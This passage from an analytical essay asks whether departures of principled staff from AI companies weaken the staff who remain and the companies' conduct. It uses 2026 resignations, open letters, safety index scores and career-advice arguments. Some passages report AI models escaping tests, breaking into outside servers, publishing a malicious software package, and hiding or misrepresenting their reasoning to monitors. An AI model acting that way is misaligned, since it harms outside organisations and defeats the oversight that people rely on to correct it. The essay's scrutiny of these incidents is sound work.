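The review by Deng and colleagues is more encouraging. In studies published before 2023, a few determined individuals mostly improvised ethics work. Later studies describe specialist jobs, routine tests for bias and written records of how systems behave, and some employees now have performance targets that include this work. A routine test can continue after the person who introduced it has left, so a company with such procedures loses less when someone resigns. But practitioners worried that these procedures could become box-ticking, and a test protects people only if someone is willing to delay the launch of a product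 that fails it.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people judge corporate ethics work, though the review reports plenty of failures. Most of the studies it covers relied on interviews, and few followed the same people over time. For one exception, researchers returned in 2023 to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, who thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. The reviewers found little research on generative AI and called for studies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

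### Tact and principle

If ethics workers succeed by persuading people, those who remain may simply be more tactful than those who left. Employers recruit for persuasiveness. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) analysed 79 job advertisements and interviews with 14 practitioners. Employers wanted managers who could win people over and remove obstacles. They also wanted passion about ethical technology and, in advertisements for policy analysts, outstanding personal integrity. The one policy analyst interviewed said the job required people to be "brave" and to keep challenging the status quo over a long time.

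Suppose an ethics staff of 100 contains 50 blunt people and 50 tactful ones, and half of each group is strongly principled. Over two years, 60% of the blunt people leave or lose their jobs, compared with 20% of the tactful ones, whatever their principles. Sixty people remain, two-thirds of them tactful, and half are still strongly principled. But if only the blunt and principled object openly, the number of open objectors falls from 25 to 10. An outsider who noticed the silence would wrongly conclude that the company had lost its conscience. (The numbers are invented.)

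Rakova and colleagues borrow the term "tempered radicals" for employees who push a company to change through small, persistent steps. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed fit that description, but others seemed content to supply information and let product teams decide. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, yet thought product managers should have the final say. A single interview cannot show whether this was a considered view about who should make decisions or value drift after years of losing arguments.

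A tactful, principled person should have a point at which she stops cooperating. Roth spent his first two weeks under Musk publicly defending Twitter's moderation work, and many outsiders thought he was a loyal executive. After he resigned, he told the journalist Kara Swisher that he had written down his limits before the takeover. One was that he would leave if Musk began to rule by edict instead of by policy.

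## What the staff who remain believe and do

In the second half of 2026, many of the staff who remained at AI companies were openly alarmed. More than 1,300 asked for ways to slow AI development down, and several senior researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned in protest. If the loss of the most principled employees had left a less principled staff, one would expect those who remained to worry less about their work and criticise it less.

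### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable, and he was not one of the safety staff.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the seven posts in which Coxon explained his decision. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". By his account, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to win the race themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

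Coxon told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview that To Vima republished, that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. He later concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. In a WIRED interview cited in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and said he did not think it was currently cutting corners, but he expected competition to eventually force it to.

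Coxon's resignation is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's conduct had got worse. It fits Hirschman's argument about alternatives. Coxon had already moved to the AI company he trusted most, and when that was not enough, he left the industry because it had no better company for him to join.

Coxon quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) mentions critics who say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Coxon's decision helps to answer these critics because he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

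His posts drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's similar message in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference largely to timing, because the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year. Leike was far more senior and made much the same complaint, so the attention a resignation gets is a poor guide to how serious the underlying problem is.

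### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

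Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, wrote that developers keep building AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. He wrote that existing methods can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but cannot make it reliably safe. To the extent there was a plan, he wrote, it was to make AIs good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He said he worked at Anthropic because he hoped to reduce the chance of extinction.

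Coxon and Marks agree about most of the facts, but Coxon left and Marks stayed. One likely reason is belief in reform (k in the threshold model), since Marks thinks his work may help. Another is that Coxon was making models more capable, so staying would have added to the danger he feared, whereas Marks can see his work as reducing it. More people may therefore leave for reasons of conscience from the teams that build models than from the teams that make them safe. The company would then keep the staff who write warnings and lose some of those who might have hesitated to build the next system, and a count of departures from its safety teams would not show this loss.

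Marks's remark that more senior employees are more concerned seems to contradict the idea that concerned people leave. It is one person's impression and could have several explanations. Senior staff may know more about unreleased models. They also have more influence, which gives the worried ones a reason to stay.

A third, less reassuring explanation is that senior staff often joined early, when fewer people came for the money. Suppose 60 of a company's first 100 employees are very concerned, as are 45 of the next 150 it hires. Senior employees would be twice as likely as junior ones to be very concerned, as Marks says, but the share across the company would have fallen from 60% to 42%. His remark is therefore compatible with staff becoming less concerned on average because of hiring rather than departures.

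Hubinger and Marks also gave up less by replying than they would have by resigning. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly warned about rogue AI and called for the industry to slow down, so they weren't contradicting him. Admitting that the company had no plan was bolder, particularly two months before it sold shares to the public.

### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter called on the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. The letter did not ask any company to slow down on its own.

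SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people working at companies that build advanced AI, including Google, Meta and small firms such as Thinking Machines. By 2 August, Willison (2026) quoted a total of 1,324. Fortune (2026) named some of the most senior signers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Coxon and Marks also signed.

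The share of staff who signed was probably small. Zeki's data covered 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies that August. If every signer had been among them, about 6% of the group would have signed. The true share could be lower, because some signers worked at smaller firms or in other roles. It could also be much higher at particular companies. For example, if 400 of a firm's 2,000 researchers and engineers had signed, the share there would be 20%.

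Signing the letter took little courage. Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their employer. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, who had also signed.

A letter from earlier in the year is a better test, because it asked the signers' own employers to turn down work. The Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing. Fewer people signed it than signed the July letter. Still, years after Google parted with Gebru and OpenAI closed its Superalignment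 team, the two companies had hundreds of staff willing to make this request publicly.

### Fears about unreleased models

More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Her 24 November article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

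Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees who knew what release would mean told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began with training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It added that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work.

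These employees' complaint about executives seems to conflict with Marks's remark about seniority. Both could be right if the most senior researchers are more worried than their juniors but the executives who decide on releases are not. Alternatively, those executives may be frightened and still choose to release. Coxon says he heard executives express fear in private that they played down in the press.

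Mills's sources are anonymous, and some were outside the companies, so her report cannot show what proportion of staff think this way. But people inside still risked talking to a journalist eight weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

### Why alarm does not rule out selection

This evidence is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the second claim, that everyone who cares has left. A weaker version could still be true, that the remaining staff are less principled than they would have been if nobody had left.

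People who sign letters or talk to journalists are not typical of their colleagues, and their number depends on events as well as on how many employees are concerned. Suppose 300 employees at a company are seriously concerned, and 100 of them sign a letter. Half of the 300 then leave. A year later, after a frightening incident, 100 of the remaining 150 sign another letter. The number of signatures is the same, although the number of concerned employees has halved.

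New evidence of danger can also raise concern faster than departures lower it. Say the average employee in a group of 100 puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and that the ten most worried people, who put it at 20%, resign. The average among the other 90 is about 3.3%. If a series of escapes by AI agents then doubles everyone's estimate, the average rises to 6.7%. The staff are now more worried than they were before anyone left, but they would have averaged 10% if the ten had stayed. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

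Plenty of new evidence emerged in 2026, and it very likely made the staff more worried. Besides the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, a model published a malicious software package that was later installed on 15 outside systems.

The closest figures from before the departures come from a 2022 survey of the wider field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that the typical machine-learning researcher surveyed saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, or 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is not far from what ordinary researchers said four years earlier, and many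 experts still put the risk much lower.

Concern is also different from principle. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction may keep working out of strong principle, believing that she is helping, or simply because she likes the work and the salary.

Staff refusals would be more revealing. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But on 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. Evidently enough of its staff were willing to do the work. Some may have refused privately, or won safeguards or delays that outsiders never heard about. Still, a company can have enough people to train its next model even when hundreds of its employees want the industry to slow down.

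### Sorting between companies

Moves between companies may also have made their staffs more different. Coxon's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic fits this, since safety researchers had been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for years. He is one of the few people who have recently worked at both, but he moved because he already thought Anthropic was better, and he knew its staff for only four months.

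OpenAI's leaders also sound concerned. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution" and argued for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's researchers had also recently used their bargaining power to press for changes in the company's policy.

Whether such sorting makes the world safer depends on where an extra principled employee does the most good. Suppose two companies each have ten principled employees and a 4% yearly chance of causing a serious accident, and five of those employees move from the first company to the second. If the first company's risk rises to 7% and the second's falls only to 3%, because it already had enough people to catch most faults, the combined risk rises from about 8% to about 10%. But if safety teams achieve little until they reach a certain size, gathering people in one company could reduce the combined risk.

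Anthropic's record suggests that hiring such people does not by itself determine how a company behaves. In February 2026, long after Leike and others from OpenAI had joined, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the commitment as unilateral, meaning that it bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called it a core safety commitment. Perhaps Anthropic would have dropped more without the former OpenAI staff.

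### Whether departures made conduct worse

The third claim, that companies behave worse because principled staff leave, is hard to establish because the departures and the worse behavior may share a cause. If leaders decide to put speed ahead of safety, that decision may both drive out safety staff and lead to careless releases. The releases would then follow the resignations even though the resignations did not cause them.

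In the invented example below, departures have no effect on conduct. Of 200 companies, 40 decide to put speed first. Each of those 40 has a 60% chance of a serious lapse, whether or not its head of safety leaves, and each of the other 160 has a 10% chance.

| | Head of safety left | Head of safety stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that put speed first | 12 lapses at 20 companies | 12 lapses at 20 companies |
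| Companies with unchanged priorities | 2 lapses at 20 companies | 14 lapses at 140 companies |
| All companies | 14 lapses at 40 companies (35%) | 26 lapses at 160 companies (16%) |

Within each of the upper rows, the lapse rate is the same whether or not the head of safety left. In the bottom row, lapses are more than twice as common where the head of safety had left, so an outsider who can see only that row might blame the departure. To avoid this mistake, the outsider would have to know what the leaders had decided, which companies rarely disclose.

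Knowing that resignations came before a company cut corners is not enough to establish that they caused it, because people can resign over what they expect the company to do. Coxon resigned because he thought competition would one day make Anthropic cut corners. If Anthropic does so in 2027, his resignation will have come first, but it would be odd to call his resignation the cause.

A departure can also improve a company's conduct. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after former employees and a journalist exposed them, and Coxon's posts brought pressure from politicians. A resignation removes a critic from inside the company, but the publicity may improve its conduct, so finding no change might mean that the two effects cancelled out.

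### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the best-known series of dated comparisons of AI companies. An independent panel grades the companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and current harms, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table compares the July 2025 scores, from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), with the July 2026 scores, from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

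| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed, although one might expect OpenAI to have fallen behind and Anthropic to have pulled ahead if departures made companies worse. The result depends on the starting point, though. OpenAI's grade improved over the year, but it fell from a C+ in the December 2025 edition, as Enterprise DNA noted, to a C seven months later.

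Rough estimates from Zeki's figures suggest that Anthropic lost the smallest share of its technical staff, OpenAI a larger share, and DeepMind, based on its latest quarter, the largest. The companies' improvement followed the same order, with Anthropic improving least and DeepMind most. This doesn't show that losing staff makes a company safer. Three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and DeepMind started with the most room to improve.

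The evidence from the other companies is no more conclusive. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The loss of so many of xAI's founders fits the third claim, but the reorganisation behind some of those exits could also have affected its safety work.

The index also captures only part of how companies behave, because it relies on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies graded in December 2025 had submitted answers. A company could raise its score by publishing a better policy after the people who would have enforced it had left. The July 2026 edition considered evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident.

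Two of its findings are more useful than the overall scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ for existential safety, the category closest to Coxon and Hubinger's concerns, even though the two companies have different histories of gaining and losing safety staff. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. When companies that gained safety researchers and companies that lost them both weaken their commitments, the most likely cause is something they share, such as competition. Departures might still explain why one company weakened its commitments more than another.

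### A study that could separate the causes

There will never be enough AI companies to compare, so a better study would compare decisions within each company. Each year, a large developer carries out many safety reviews of new models, features and internal uses of AI. Researchers could record how many of the recommended tests a team completed, whether managers accepted its advice to delay, and whether outside evaluators later found a serious fault the team had missed.

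Researchers would then need absences unrelated to the company's priorities. Parental leave is a good candidate because its timing rarely depends on the chief executive's recent decisions. The employee also usually returns, so researchers could check whether the quality of reviews recovers then.

The study would have to separate the effect of losing a principled member from the effect of being short-staffed, which makes any team do worse. The confidential survey needed to test the threshold model could identify the most principled employees beforehand. Researchers would then compare reviews done while a highly principled employee was away with reviews done while an equally skilled but less principled one was away. If serious faults got past review 30% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the difference would be due to principle.

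An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 290 reviews of each kind, or roughly 65 from each of the nine companies in the index, counting both kinds. It would take more if a few teams supplied most of the reviews, because reviews from the same team tend to be similar.

Temporary absences would not capture all the effects of a resignation. Colleagues know that someone on leave is coming back, so they have less reason to lose hope or look for other jobs. A few months without one tester also would not reproduce what happened when the superalignment team lost Sutskever.

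Researchers could use Anthropic's stock listing to study permanent departures. Early employees will find it easier to leave once they can sell their shares, and the terms of the listing, not a change in safety policy, set that date. Researchers could check whether teams with many early employees then lose more people than other teams, and whether their reviews get worse by comparison. However, newly rich employees who stay may also object more freely, which would tend to improve the reviews and hide some of the damage done by the departures.

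## Whether a principled employee should stay: the replacement argument

If companies behave worse when they lose principled employees, those employees have a reason to stay, and others like them have a reason to join. How strong that reason is depends on who would take the job instead and what that person would do differently. People who worry about AI disagree about its strength, partly because they disagree about the risks and partly because they make different guesses about the replacement.

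### Soares's appeal and the reply

In *Request* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of extinction from AI, asked people to stop work that makes AI more capable. He called this work "highly anti-social" because he expected that building human-level AI before anyone understood it would kill everyone. He thinks humanity must build such systems eventually, so he wasn't asking for a permanent halt. He exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes makes AI more capable as an unwanted side effect.

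Some readers thought the exemption gave people an excuse. Soares agreed that some would rationalise, but said plenty of others were advancing AI deliberately and it was worth asking them to stop. A job hunter asked whether the appeal covered building web pages for OpenAI or working at a hedge fund that invests in AI. Another reader advised him to build products with existing AI, but to avoid even supporting work for a frontier company.

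*Devil's Advocate*, partly a reply to Soares, describes three possible results of asking conscientious people to avoid a dangerous field. If few people have the right skills, progress slows. If the field has too few contributors to sustain itself, it may make no progress. But if it already has a critical mass, the work continues with less conscientious people doing it. The essay said AI had reached that point, and urged thoughtful people to join the strongest teams and be a voice of reason there.

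But a field can have a critical mass and still be short of talent. The pay of leading AI researchers suggests that companies expect each one to speed up their work. An appeal like Soares's might therefore slow AI down a little but also leave less careful people building it, and it isn't clear which effect would matter more.

One commenter on *Devil's Advocate* pointed out that the advice depends on a company's chances, since a conscientious recruit should spend her time elsewhere if the company is doomed whatever its staff do. Another argued that conscience affects only whether people are willing to build AI, and that nobody who refuses can keep a job at a company that exists to build it. But employees also have choices short of refusal, such as insisting on another test or objecting to a political donation, as some of OpenAI's researchers did.

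Soares was addressing people like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, so a safety researcher could fully agree with the appeal and still stay in her job.

### A calculation with a replacement

Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to stay at an AI company. Her work there does 10 units of good (V) and 4 of harm (C), perhaps because it helps the company sell its products. If she left, a replacement would do a share r of both. Outside the company she could do work worth 3 (U), but somebody else would do half of it anyway. A public resignation would add 1 (S) by alerting politicians and the public. She does more good by staying if

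(1 − r)(V − C) > 0.5U + S

The right-hand side, the value of leaving, is 2.5. If r is 0.8, staying is worth only 1.2, so she should leave. If r is 0.3, staying is worth 4.2, so she should stay. The two sides balance when r is about 0.58. The table shows how other assumptions change the answer. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Assumptions | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
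| r = 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | Leave |
| r = 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | Stay |
| r = 0.8, and others would do all of the outside work anyway | 1.2 | 1 | Stay |
| r = 0.3, and nobody else would do the outside work | 4.2 | 4 | Stay, just |
| r = 0.3, and her work does 7 units of harm | 2.1 | 2.5 | Leave |

Some people made the argument in the third row after the departures from OpenAI. If grants for outside safety research are scarce, a researcher who turns down a company job either goes without funding or takes a grant that somebody else would have received, and the company hires someone less concerned. Either way, someone who cares less replaces someone who cares a lot in safety work.

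That argument fails if outside organisations have money but can't find staff, as in the fourth row. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, offers some evidence of this, noting that government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match the companies' pay.

Using the same r for good and harm also leaves out the main point of the adverse selection argument, that the replacement would care less. That replacement might do only 30% of the good but all of the harm. Staying would then be worth 7, because if the researcher left, 70% of the good would be lost and none of the harm prevented.

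The calculation is less favourable to someone who builds more capable models. Say her job does 1 unit of good and 6 of harm. If a replacement would do the same harm and no good, staying is worth 1, less than the 2.5 she could achieve by leaving. To justify staying, she has to believe that the replacement would do more harm than she does. If he would do 9 units of harm, staying is worth 4. *Devil's Advocate* relies on this stronger assumption, since it encourages conscientious people to join AI teams in general, not just safety teams.

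### How easily a company could replace her

80,000 Hours thinks the argument that someone else would do the job anyway is weak. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do it less well. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. If a company hires everyone who meets its standard, a new recruit displaces nobody, because the next candidate gets a job too. Her r is then close to zero, which increases both the good she does by taking a useful job and the harm she does by taking a harmful one.

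*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote shortly before joining a safety team at a leading AI company, says, however, that far more people want to join these teams than the companies have room for. The researcher was unsure whether the next-best candidate would be much worse.

Both accounts could be right. A team with five vacancies and 500 applicants can easily replace a junior recruit, but it may be unable to replace a researcher who knows the company's systems and has her managers' trust. The replacement argument is therefore usually stronger for an experienced employee thinking of leaving than for a newcomer thinking of applying.

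The argument for staying is also stronger where few of the employee's colleagues share her concerns. *Ten people on the inside* argues that even ten thoughtful people with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the danger from a careless developer, and that "Ten is much better than zero." But ten people without authority may struggle to impose safeguards, because almost any useful one makes somebody's work harder.

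Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, studied AI risk for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained why he was joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He acknowledged that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who worry about AI, but he thought his background suited him especially well to this job. This amounts to claiming a low r in the calculation.

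Carlsmith put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought a wiser world would not yet let any company try to build superintelligence. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm on balance, but he was unsure and did not think the question decisive. He wrote that an employee should expect by default to strengthen whatever her employer is doing, but that the effect of her particular work can outweigh this. One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for turning the job down. The reader thought Carlsmith could do more by campaigning for an international treaty, which amounts to saying that he had set U too low.

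### The case against safety jobs at AI companies

Critics of these jobs think safety researchers overestimate the good they do and underestimate the harm. Some worry that a company may use the researchers' work for publicity, which *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* calls safetywashing. Some critics argue that a safety team does more to make a company look safe than to make it safe, so investors and regulators let it take more risks.

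Taken literally, this implies that AI companies would do less harm if they spent less on safety, which is hard to accept without evidence that investors and regulators are so easily reassured. The argument also gives a researcher little reason to leave quietly, since her departure changes nothing if any competent replacement would make the company look just as respectable. A public resignation might damage the company's reputation, especially if she had given it much of its credibility.

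A second worry is that safety research makes products better. Training chatbots on human feedback, a method Leike helped invent, made models easier to control and more useful. 80,000 Hours says this arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall.

Employees may also overestimate their influence. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that changing a company's priorities is "probably far harder than you think", and notes that some of those who gave up on OpenAI in 2024 were extremely senior. It adds that staff do have some power, since Altman kept his job in 2023 because employees supported him. But safety staff more often need to overrule a chief executive than to support one.

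Some people stay so that they can warn the public if something goes badly wrong. But a company may show its most alarming results only to senior staff, and managers are unlikely to trust an employee with secrets again after she has warned the public once. If the danger grows gradually, she may keep waiting for clearer proof, much like the officials who, Hirschman warned, can always find a reason not to resign yet.

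Others argue that one person's contribution to the harm is negligible. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who calculated that about 6,000 authors attended the 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the effort. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. If those 6,000 people together raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, each person's share would be about 13,000 expected deaths. 80,000 Hours doesn't completely rule out the adviser's argument, but is wary of it because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

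### Value drift

The replacement argument assumes that a principled employee will remain more principled than her replacement would be. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* advises people to expect their views to move towards those of the people they read and talk to every day. Someone whose wealth depends on a company's success may also find it harder to think clearly about the risks. 80,000 Hours adds that most employees who praise their company's work are honest, but that they work there partly because they believe in its decisions.

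In the example with r at 0.3, staying was worth 4.2 because the researcher did much more good than her replacement would. If that difference shrinks by 10% a year, staying will be worth slightly less than 2.5 after five years. She should then leave, but by then she may no longer see any reason to.

She will also influence her colleagues. Suppose a team has one member whose level of principle (θ in the threshold model) is 0.9 and nine members at 0.4, and over a year each member moves a tenth of the way towards the average of the others. She falls to 0.85 and each colleague rises to about 0.406. Her loss of 0.05 equals their combined gain, so the team's average is unchanged. But a team may need one person who will refuse to approve a dangerous release more than it needs nine who are very slightly more worried. In a real company, the influence is also likely to be less even, because pay and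 promotion push everyone in the same direction.

A newcomer may change her mind for good reasons rather than through drift. She may learn that the company is more careful than she thought, or that a danger she feared is unlikely. Carlsmith planned to keep talking to people with different views of AI, but he would not rule out learning things that brought his views closer to those of his new colleagues. He also said that if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. Such a condition is useful because he can check it even if his opinions have changed.

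### Work that is wrong whoever else would do it

Some people think this calculation is the wrong way to decide. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes this research, but if he refuses the job, it will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who cares only about results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored the fact that people are especially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.

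The honest participants in the Zurich experiments seem to have felt something similar, since they were reluctant to do harmful work even when refusing would not have prevented the harm. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would certainly do it instead.

This objection is strongest against jobs like George's, in which the work itself does the harm. A safety researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities is in a different position, even though she works for the company that builds it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says it is reasonable to feel bad about working for such a company, even in a role that promotes safety. Carlsmith distinguishes whether a job is permissible from whether it does good. He has a strong intuition that at least some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are right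 to be there, but he does not offer a full argument for it.

### Career advice

In its guide, 80,000 Hours gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It favours jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks, such as safety research and protecting models from theft. It advises people to avoid most other jobs at leading AI companies, including sales and research on more powerful models, unless they strongly trust the company's leaders.

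80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice. In the original version, from June 2023, it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety as an advantage of working there, and thought that many jobs making AI more capable, especially junior ones, would not be harmful. In August 2024, after the resignations from OpenAI's superalignment team, it revised the advice to say that the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a major reason to join. This weakens the case for working at a company in order to be a moderating influence on it.

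More recently, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at these companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who stayed and challenged the company's political activities, as well as two who left, Kokotajlo and Jade Leung. Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies it advises people about. Its guide is still hard to read as an advertisement, since it warns readers that an AI company they join could cause an existential catastrophe.

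Much of the practical advice is about keeping the option to leave. 80,000 Hours recommends that an employee have friends outside the company, so that some of the people she talks to don't depend on the company's success for their income. It also tells her to notice if her job changes, because it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try for other roles instead. In the 2023 version of its advice, it suggested saving enough to live on for six to twelve months. Savings also help someone who intends to stay, because they make it safer to object.

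### Which premises can be checked

People who favour staying and people who favour leaving rely on different premises, most of which are open to evidence.

| Premise | Which side needs it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The next person would care less | Staying | Compare first-choice recruits with those who got the job because someone else declined |
| The company could easily replace a useful employee | Leaving | Record how long posts stay empty and what successors achieve |
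| Safety teams make outsiders too trusting | Leaving | Show officials and investors descriptions of a company that differ only in whether it has a safety team |
| Outside organisations lack people more than money | Leaving | Count their unfilled posts and the good grant applications that funders reject |
| Principled staff keep their principles | Staying | Survey the same people from their first week onwards |
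| Some work is wrong whoever else would do it | Leaving | None, because this is a moral question |

Personnel records can't determine V and C, which depend on how dangerous advanced AI is and how much safety research can reduce the danger. Experts disagree widely about both, so two researchers could agree that a replacement would do 60% as much as they do and still make opposite choices about whether to stay.

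The first check in the table should cover only jobs that the first-choice candidate turned down for reasons unrelated to the company, because people who turn down a job on principle may differ from other first-choice candidates.
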